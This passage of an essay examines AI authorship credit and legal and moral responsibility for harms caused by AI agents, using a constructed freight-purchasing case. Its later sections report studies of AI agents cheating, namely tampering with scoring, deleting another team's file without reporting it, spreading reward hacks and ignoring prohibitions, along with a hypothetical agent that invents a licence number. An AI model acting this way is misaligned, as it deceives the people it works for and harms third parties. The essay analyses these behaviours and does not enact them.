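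Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (the model 6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their part was to verify the result carefully, then simplify and clarify the treatment.

Other papers from the same month describe similar arrangements in more detail. *Online Transportation via Shifted Geometric Scales* (2026) includes a checklist that rates the AI's contribution to the approach, proofs and writing as comparable to a human co-author's, while people came up with the research question. *What remains of the planar induced minor conjectures?* (2026) credits GPT-6 Astra with the proofs in two of its sections.

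*Polynomial Lower Bounds for Steiner Shortcuts via Test Functions* (2026) includes a disclosure that describes the human and AI contributions in three sentences, more clearly than a single percentage would. ChatGPT 6 Astra found the main result with very little interaction, but its proof was complicated. The human authors simplified the proof over many rounds, with some help from AI, until they had a general method that gave a short proof of a slightly weaker result. They then gave this method to Astra, which found the particular functions they needed for a stronger result.

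All these disclosures distinguish the AI from the human authors, even when it did work that would normally earn a person authorship. The reason may be that the human authors take responsibility for the results. *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026) states that Claude Opus 5.5 discovered the first versions of both main results, but that the human authors verified the final results and "take full responsibility for them".

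The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, says an author must contribute substantially to the work, help to draft or revise it, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for it. In 2023, the committee added that journals should not list chatbots as authors, because chatbots cannot be responsible for the accuracy and integrity of the work. *Nature* adopted a similar rule that year for similar reasons.

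The medical rules offer a useful comparison for the spanning-tree paper, though they do not apply to it because it is a computer science preprint. The AI contributed more of the ideas than anyone, but it cannot be accountable for them as Khanna, Putterman and Song can. The three can reasonably count verifying and simplifying the proof as their contribution, because other researchers need a proof they can follow and trust.

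This approach treats authorship partly as a status reserved for those who can answer for the work. Katie Evans and her colleagues made a similar argument about collaborators. The drawback is that a list of authors no longer shows who had the ideas. A hiring committee judging how inventive a candidate is would also have to read the AI disclosure.

Verification may become a smaller part of the human contribution. Aaronson says that AI proofs of major results now routinely come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Someone still has to make sure that the statement the computer checked is the one in the paper, and that the paper credits earlier work fairly.

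A frank disclosure of an AI's contribution could put a patent at risk. If three engineers wrote that an AI had generated all the main ideas behind their new engine, a competitor could use that statement as evidence that none of them had conceived it.

### Functional equivalence

Mukherjee and Chang think that rules based on the origin of a contribution, such as protecting only the human parts, fail when nobody can tell whether it came from the person or the AI. A rule that ignores contributions would treat a novelist who used AI for one paragraph like someone who used it for the whole book. A separate rule for each kind of work would require a test to decide which rule applies, and people would argue about the test instead.

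They also reject dividing royalties according to each side's contribution, because they see no reliable way to measure it. A few random codes can easily inflate a text's "human contribution" score, which supports them on this point.

Mukherjee and Chang instead propose functional equivalence. If people have kept reasonable records and still cannot separate the human and AI contributions, the law should, in their view, treat those contributions as equivalent and give the rights to the human who orchestrated the work. Mukherjee and Chang present this as a practical default and do not claim that people and machines are morally equal.

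In copyright, the law would presume human authorship if the applicant:

- identifies the person who initiated and orchestrated the work;
- keeps records, such as prompts, edits and the versions of the models used;
- certifies that a person reviewed and approved the final work.

Clear evidence that the AI had produced the work without meaningful human orchestration would defeat the presumption.

In patent law, the proposal would treat the people who directed the AI's search, verified the result and reduced it to practice as the inventors, even if the AI had the decisive idea. They would have to tell the patent office what the AI contributed. The researchers with the new molecule could then disclose everything and keep their patent, which is a clear advantage over the present rule. But the law would have to change, because reducing an invention to practice does not currently make someone an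 inventor.

A British copyright statute of 1988 similarly treats the person who makes the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author.

Functional equivalence has some of the problems that Mukherjee and Chang find in other proposals. It applies only when no one can separate the contributions, so someone still has to decide whether they can be separated. "Meaningful human orchestration" is also about as vague as the "meaningful control" they reject as unworkable. And the rule could favor writers whose work is harder to tell apart from the AI's. A writer whose records clearly show that the AI wrote chapter three would lose the rights to that chapter, while one whose records are complete but don't settle who wrote what could keep the rights to the whole book.

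Another objection is that machines don't need a reward to produce text. Mukherjee and Chang reply that their proposal gives rights only to people. But copyright and patents are meant to encourage work that people might not otherwise do, and a person may need little encouragement to type a request. The Copyright Office concluded that nobody had made the case for giving AI-generated material more protection. Mukherjee and Chang accept that if AI makes inventing easy, the patent system could fill with minor variations, and that AI trained on existing works could make culture more uniform.

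### Who wrote the freight memo

The rules would probably apply as follows to the original freight memo and to the later one, in which the buyer asked for fixed delivery days and the agent added the argument about overtime.

| Rule | Original memo | Memo with fixed delivery days |
|---|---|---|
| US copyright | No author: the buyer supplied only a target and a deadline | No author for the agent's text: her wish for fixed days is an idea |
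| The approach in Li v. Liu | Weak claim: she gave one short instruction | Stronger claim: she revised the plan, though not its wording |
| Medical journals' conditions | Not an author: she only reviewed and signed it | Possibly an author, if she also revised the draft and accepted responsibility for it |
| Functional equivalence | The presumption does not apply, because the log shows who did what | It may apply to the overtime argument, if the records cannot show where it came from |

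Under US copyright law, an employer normally owns what its employees write at work, and the law even treats the employer as the author. But this rule applies only to human-authored works, and the memo is not one. If the buyer rewrote the introduction in her own words, the company would own the copyright in the introduction but have none in the rest.

Under functional equivalence, the company could have rights in the overtime argument, but it is unclear who the orchestrator would be. The buyer guided the exchange, but someone else at the company may have written the standing instructions that led the agent to look for savings in the warehouse. Mukherjee and Chang would allow either the human orchestrator or the "commissioning entity" to hold the rights. The second option suits a company but does not settle which person deserves the credit.

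The choice of a carrier is unlikely to be patentable, but suppose the memo also described a new clamp for securing pallets. If the buyer had worked out the mechanism and asked the agent to draw it, she would be the inventor, even though she had no copyright in the agent's description. If she had asked only for something to stop the pallets sliding, and the agent had devised the mechanism, she probably would not be the inventor. The USPTO would still presume she was the inventor if the application named her.

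For the company's own purposes, a note like the mathematicians' disclosures would be more useful than a single name at the top of the original memo. It could record that the buyer set the target and deadline, the agent chose the carrier and wrote the text, and nobody checked the licence.

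## Deciding who answers for a harm

Suppose the unlicensed carrier in the constructed freight case has been skipping inspections, and one of its trucks with worn brakes injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian will want an explanation, money for the medical bills and perhaps someone to blame. Normally he would start with whoever chose the carrier, but here an AI agent chose it.

### Control and knowledge

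Since Aristotle, most philosophers have accepted that people deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what it might lead to. A driver who has a stroke without warning fails the control condition, and a nurse who injects the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the bottle fails the knowledge condition.

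Someone can also meet these conditions before the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he crashes, but he could control how much he drank, and he knew he would be driving home. We therefore trace his blame for the crash back to his decision to drink. With AI systems, much of the disagreement is about how far back blame can be traced, and how much a person must have known at that point.

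### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would cause harms for which nobody was responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control and predict its behaviour.
2. Some machines act on rules they have learned from experience, which neither the manufacturer nor the operator can control or predict.
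3. Therefore neither of them is responsible for what the machine does under those rules.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either.
5. Therefore nobody is responsible, even if the harm is one for which someone should answer.

A harmful error in a conventional program can usually be traced to somebody's mistake, such as a safety check that a programmer left out. Matthias thought that machines that learn would break this connection. He saw two options for society, which could give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or live with a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close. Gervais and Nay give the example of a trading system that works out by itself how to manipulate a market, although no programmer, deployer or user intended it to.

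The second premise still largely holds, because nobody can predict everything a language model will do, even though most models stop learning before people start to use them. The first is more doubtful, because it leaves unclear what people have to be able to predict. Someone could have known that an agent told to save 10% by Friday might cut corners, even if nobody could have known that the freight agent would pick this carrier. The owner of an aggressive dog can't predict whom it will bite, but we still blame her for letting it loose. If people need to foresee only the kind of harm, the gap shrinks to harms of a kind that nobody had reason to expect.

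### Replies to Matthias

Sven Nyholm replies that machines such as self-driving cars rarely act alone. People set the machines' goals, supervise them and can stop or change them, so Nyholm regards the work as a collaboration in which the humans are in charge and answer for it much as a manager answers for a subordinate's work. We can also blame operators who choose not to supervise, as MJ Rathbun's operator did.

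This reply works better for some harms than for others. A little carelessness in setting up an agent can lead to a very large harm, and it may seem unfair to blame the person for all of it. The same problem arises in ordinary life, where a driver who glances at his phone may hit nobody or kill a child. It is harder when the harm results from small decisions by many people, as with MJ Rathbun. We can then use Nyholm's account to work out where to look for blame, but the blame we find, even added together, may be too small for the harm.

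Daniel Tigard thinks the gap is an illusion. Holding someone responsible can mean judging their character, demanding their reasons or making them bear the consequences, and one of these may be appropriate when another is not. The company can explain how its agent chose the carrier and pay the pedestrian's bills even if no employee deserves blame. Tigard is right that people often ask for blame when they need an explanation or compensation. But Matthias could reply that this describes the gap without removing it, because a family that wants to know whose fault a death was doesn't get an answer when a company pays.

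John Danaher accepts that some responsibility gaps are real, but argues that they may be tolerable and sometimes even welcome. He is thinking of tragic choices, where every option wrongs someone. For example, a doctor with one intensive-care bed and two dying patients will live with the decision for years. If a machine made it, nobody would have to. This argument has some force for hospital beds but little for freight, because choosing a carrier isn't a tragic choice and leaving it to a machine doesn't spare anyone a moral burden worth avoiding.

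### The moral crumple zone

People may also respond to a gap by blaming the wrong person. A car's crumple zone is the part that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. This is usually the operator nearest to the event, and blaming them protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

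In 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* reports that prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. They charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television show at the time and later pleaded guilty. She bore some responsibility, because her job was to watch the road and she could have braked. But people are bad at watching a machine for hours when it rarely needs them, and Uber decided to rely on one person to do it.

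The freight buyer had even less control than the backup driver, because she probably saw the memo too late to stop the contract. Yet hers is the only human signature in the file. In the experiments on the bank hack, participants tended to rate a human above a machine that played the same part, which suggests that many people would start with her. To avoid this, an investigator should establish what she could have changed with the time, information and authority she had.

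### Intent as a legal tool

Courts have to decide cases before philosophers agree about machine minds. Gervais and Nay argue that they can, because legal intent has never been simply a description of someone's mental state. Judges and juries infer it from conduct. They also ascribe it to corporations, which have no minds, by treating an employee's state of mind as the company's or by combining what several employees knew. On this account, the law uses intent to decide which promises count, how much blame an offender deserves and when stricter duties apply.

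Gervais and Nay separate three layers of legal questions:

- Status: is the AI system a legal person, with rights and duties of its own?
- Attribution: whose conduct is it, and should a court treat it as intentional?
- Governance: which liability rules, regulations and insurance will control the risk and compensate victims?

They answer no to the first question and think the others can still be pursued. A system whose conduct is treated as intentional does not effectively become a person, as a critic could object, because they apply attribution to one area of law at a time. Conduct that is intentional for a damages claim need not be intentional for a criminal charge. Attribution also gives the system no rights and leaves a human being or a company liable.

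For the attribution layer, they propose five factors, which apply to the freight agent roughly as follows.

| Factor | Why it matters | The freight agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | A wide gap between instruction and behaviour makes the system less like a mechanical extension of its user | Strong: no person chose the carrier or the one-year term |
| Goal persistence | Courts already treat persistence in the face of obstacles as a sign of purpose | Unknown until someone reads the log |
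| Inducement of reliance | Designers who make a system seem trustworthy can expect people to trust it | Moderate: the carrier relied on its signature and the buyer on its memo |
| Opacity | If nobody can reconstruct a decision, victims may be unable to prove what any human intended | Depends on the quality of the log |
| Deployment context | Dangerous fields and vulnerable users justify a lower threshold | Fairly weak: this was a business purchase, although bad trucks endanger the public |

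The first two factors concern how purposeful the behaviour was. The other three are mostly reasons for holding somebody liable either way. Opacity is the clearest case, since an agent does not become more purposeful when its owner deletes the logs. Gervais and Nay could accept this, because they want to justify treating conduct as intentional and don't claim to discover intentions. But a jury that hears the word "intentional" may take it literally. Gervais and Nay also give the factors no weights, so two judges could agree on every factor and still reach different decisions.

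### Risky agents without intentions

The law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the opposite description of the machine:

1. In many areas of law, liability depends on what someone intended.
2. Current AI programs do not have intentions in the way people do.
3. If liability still depended on intention, people could escape it by using AI.
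4. Therefore courts should judge the use of AI by objective standards, such as reasonable care.

The people and companies behind the AI have to meet an objective standard, which compares their conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever they were thinking. They may answer for what the program did on their behalf, for training or supervising it badly, or for offering others a program with foreseeable dangers. Ayres and Balkin add that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human with an AI agent. If a company would have to check licences when a clerk hires carriers, it also has to make sure they are checked when software does the hiring.

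Ayres and Balkin also explain why courts sometimes look at what a person actually thought. In Counterman v. Colorado, a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court required proof that the speaker understood his words would frighten people, because people might otherwise keep quiet for fear of prosecution. A program has no freedom of speech to lose and does not censor itself out of fear, so they see no reason to give it the same protection.

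Gervais and Nay cite this essay as an example of denying that machines can have intentions and always tracing responsibility to a human. But Ayres and Balkin also want courts to presume, where necessary, that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. Both proposals would therefore let a court attribute intent to the freight agent, and both would hold people liable.

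Gervais and Nay differ from Ayres and Balkin on what a court would need to know about the agent. For Gervais and Nay, the court would need to know whether the agent kept pursuing its goal when something blocked it, so the behavioural tests of intention could become evidence. For Ayres and Balkin, such tests matter mainly as evidence of risk, because an agent that hires unlicensed carriers due to bad design is as dangerous as one that does so to save money.

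Ayres and Balkin's approach is simpler and would probably produce more predictable decisions, but it is less convincing for serious crimes. Where the law would require proof that a human acted recklessly, knowingly or purposely, they propose to require reasonableness from the people who design, maintain and use an AI program. Taken literally, this could make someone a criminal for carelessness alone because he used software. Gervais and Nay would still require that a person knowingly took the risk.

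### Contracts made by electronic agents

Contract law has needed the fewest changes. In Lucy v. Zehmer (1954), a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later claimed he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct would have seemed serious to a reasonable person, whatever he privately intended.

American statutes apply a similar idea to software. Gervais and Nay explain that under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and the federal E-SIGN Act, a company can make a contract through an "electronic agent" without anyone reviewing it at the time. The company's decision to use the system for such deals counts as the intent a contract requires. Ayres and Balkin cite Connecticut's version, under which two electronic agents can make a contract with each other even if no human knew the terms.

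In the freight case, the company let the agent sign contracts, so the one-year term probably binds the company even though nobody there chose it. If the company had secretly limited the agent to three-month contracts, the carrier might still be able to enforce the full year. A company that presents an agent as able to sign gives it what lawyers call apparent authority, and the other side may rely on that. The company's best defence concerns the carrier's licence. If the carrier falsely claimed to have one, or if local law makes contracts with unlicensed carriers void, the company may be able to escape the contract without raising the AI's role.

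Gervais and Nay also point out that companies generally answer for false statements their agents make while doing their jobs. The AI agents in their negotiation experiment invented budget limits without being told to, so this is a practical risk for any company that lets an AI bargain.

In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), the airline tried to avoid responsibility for wrong information its chatbot had given a customer about bereavement fares. According to Just Security, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. Gervais and Nay would deny AI systems legal personhood partly because the people in control could use it to shift the blame, and the case illustrates that risk.

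### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In Garcia, a Florida mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become intensely attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI platform. She alleged that the chatbot was designed to keep him talking, and that when he mentioned suicide, it did not refer him to help or trigger an effective safeguard. He killed himself soon afterwards. She claimed that the companies had been negligent and had made a defective product, so she did not have to argue that the chatbot meant to harm him.

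The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot was a neutral tool for users' creative expression and that its replies were protected speech. In 2025, the court let the case proceed, and it later refused to allow an immediate appeal. In Gervais and Nay's reading, the judge considered how the chatbot behaved and whether the companies could foresee that users would come to depend on it, and did not treat the chatbot's lack of consciousness as decisive. But when deciding whether to dismiss a case, a court generally assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the decision showed only that such a claim can proceed.

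No jury tested the allegations, because the parties reported in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle. Character.AI, which had faced other lawsuits over the deaths of minors, went bankrupt in October 2026, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026). People with good claims may recover only part of what a bankrupt company owes them, and no theory of intent can solve that problem. That risk strengthens Gervais and Nay's case for compulsory insurance and shared compensation funds.

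Garcia is an imperfect precedent for the freight agent. American courts long treated software as information or a service rather than a product, and Gervais and Nay note that an appeals court did so with a risk-assessment tool for judges. They think courts are more willing to apply product law to software sold to the general public. A purchasing agent for companies falls between these two cases, so the injured pedestrian might find it easier to sue the company that hired the carrier than the AI's developer.

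### Recklessness and intent to harm

The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on for their criminal laws, distinguishes four states of mind. The table describes four hypothetical people at the company who could each have contributed to the accident in a different way.

| State of mind | What it requires | In the freight case |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person aimed at the result | Someone wanted the pedestrian hurt |
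| Knowledge | The person was practically certain of the result | Someone knew the brakes would fail on that journey |
| Recklessness | The person knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and went ahead anyway | A manager knew the agent ignored licences and still let it sign |
| Negligence | The person should have known of such a risk | A manager never looked into what the agent might do |

Hardly anyone who deploys an AI agent wants it to injure people, so the important boundary is between the last two rows. Gervais and Nay suggest applying recklessness to the decision to deploy. The prosecutor would only have to show that the manager knew the agent was dangerous in this way and used it anyway, not that he foresaw this carrier or this truck. A manager who avoided testing the agent because he feared what he might find could also be held responsible, since American courts sometimes treat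 such "willful blindness" as knowledge.

The bar is high in practice. Just Security compares two prosecutions. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, arguing that executives had known about the design flaw and chosen to save money. The jury acquitted the company. In California, Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs that had been out of control or threatened people and other dogs about 30 times. She ignored advice to muzzle them, and they killed a neighbour. The state's Supreme Court held that she could be guilty of murder if she knew she was endangering someone's life, even without thinking a death was highly probable.

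A long series of specific warnings counted against Knoller, even though she had not wanted her neighbour to die and could not have predicted the day or the victim. The comparison suggests that repeated reports that this agent was hiring unlicensed carriers might make a deployer reckless, but a vague awareness that AI can go wrong would not.

Being an accomplice to a crime normally requires more than recklessness. American prosecutors usually have to prove that the helper meant the crime to succeed, so a developer whose general-purpose model helps a fraudster is not an accomplice just because it knew that some users would commit fraud. In the Volkswagen case, by contrast, managers knew about the cheating software and encouraged engineers to hide it, so prosecutors did not need to argue about unforeseen risks.

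### What a deployer can know in advance

Matthias's argument depends on nobody being able to predict what a learning machine will do. Researchers now publish figures on how often AI agents use means nobody authorised. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Rates among the 20 models ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

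"Cheating" here covers tampering with the scoring, defeating the purpose of the task and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. This resembles the freight case, in which the agent achieved the saving in a way the buyer would have rejected.

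The figures are not precise. The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 4.1%, with a margin running from 1.2% to 7.8%, and none of the rates is the chance that a given agent will hire an unlicensed carrier. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers, although it says it pays for the public ones itself. But a deployer doesn't need an exact figure to know that a risk exists. Suppose that an agent signs 200 contracts a year and that the rates did carry over. The worst model would cheat on about 126 of them and the best on one or two. Even with the best model, the chance of at least one case in the year would be about 80%, if the runs are independent:

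1 − (1 − 0.008)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.80

Other studies support the general warning. AISI, a British government institute, found that models cheated in evaluations without being specifically prompted to, and described its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. When the agents were told only that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. A company that runs several purchasing agents from a shared file should therefore expect one agent's shortcut to spread.

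Instructions reduce the risk but don't remove it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks with and without orders not to cheat. The strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under one of the warnings. These were hacking tasks, which may lead to more cheating than office work does. Still, a deployer who writes "use only licensed carriers" in the prompt has taken a sensible step, but a separate program that blocks any contract without a valid licence number would be much safer.

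Whether such a check is part of reasonable care depends partly on its cost. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that someone is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

cost of precaution < probability of harm × size of loss

If looking up a licence costs $2, and there is a 1% chance of a mistake that costs $50,000, the expected loss is $500 and skipping the check is negligent. The published error rates make it much harder for a company to claim it had no reason to consider such a mistake. They are weaker evidence of recklessness, which requires that someone at the company knew about the risk, so a prosecutor would want an email in which a manager discussed the figures.

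European inquiries into AI agents that entered outside systems may bring further evidence of what companies knew about such risks.

### Who answers in the freight case

Who answers for the harm depends on what the company had done before the accident. In one version, nobody at the company had thought about licences. In another, the company required a check, tested the agent and chose a model with a low cheating rate, but the agent recorded a licence number it had invented. The table assumes the pedestrian can sue a company for hiring a carrier carelessly.

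| Approach | Nobody had thought about licences | The agent got round a careful check |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | Nobody, if no one could have predicted this choice | Nobody |
| Nyholm | Whoever let the agent sign without supervision | The same people, though they deserve little blame |
| Tigard | The company explains and pays; a careless manager may also deserve blame | The company explains and pays, and there may be no one to blame |
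| Danaher | Probably no gap, because someone was careless | A real gap, with no tragic choice to make it welcome |
| Gervais and Nay | The company | Probably still the company, because the agent was doing its assigned job |
| Ayres and Balkin | The company, for failing to take reasonable care | The company, if it would have answered for a clerk who did the same; perhaps the developer, if its design was unreasonably risky |

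Under either legal approach, the company pays in both versions. An employer usually has to pay for harm that a clerk carelessly causes at work, even if it chose and trained the clerk well, and neither approach would leave the company better off for using software instead. The company would find it especially hard to disown the contract if it also claimed rights in the agent's memo under functional equivalence.

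The answers differ on blame. In the first version, I think Matthias's conclusion is wrong. Hiring carriers without checking their licences is a long-known danger, and whoever let the agent sign contracts had the control and knowledge to prevent it. In the second version, he may be right that nobody deserves blame for the choice of carrier. The pedestrian can still get an explanation and compensation, which is most of what Tigard thinks we should want.

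The lawyers would also disagree about punishment. If the agent's invented licence number deceived the company's insurer, a civil court following either approach might treat the deception as intentional and make the company repay the money. Gervais and Nay would require more for a criminal conviction: a person who knew that the agent invented such things and kept using it. There is no such person in the second version. Ayres and Balkin's standard would probably also clear the company, because it took reasonable care. But if a manager had been careless without realising it, their standard could lead to a conviction that Gervais and Nay would reject.

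The buyer comes out of most of these versions fairly well, unless she knew that no licensed carrier could save 10%.
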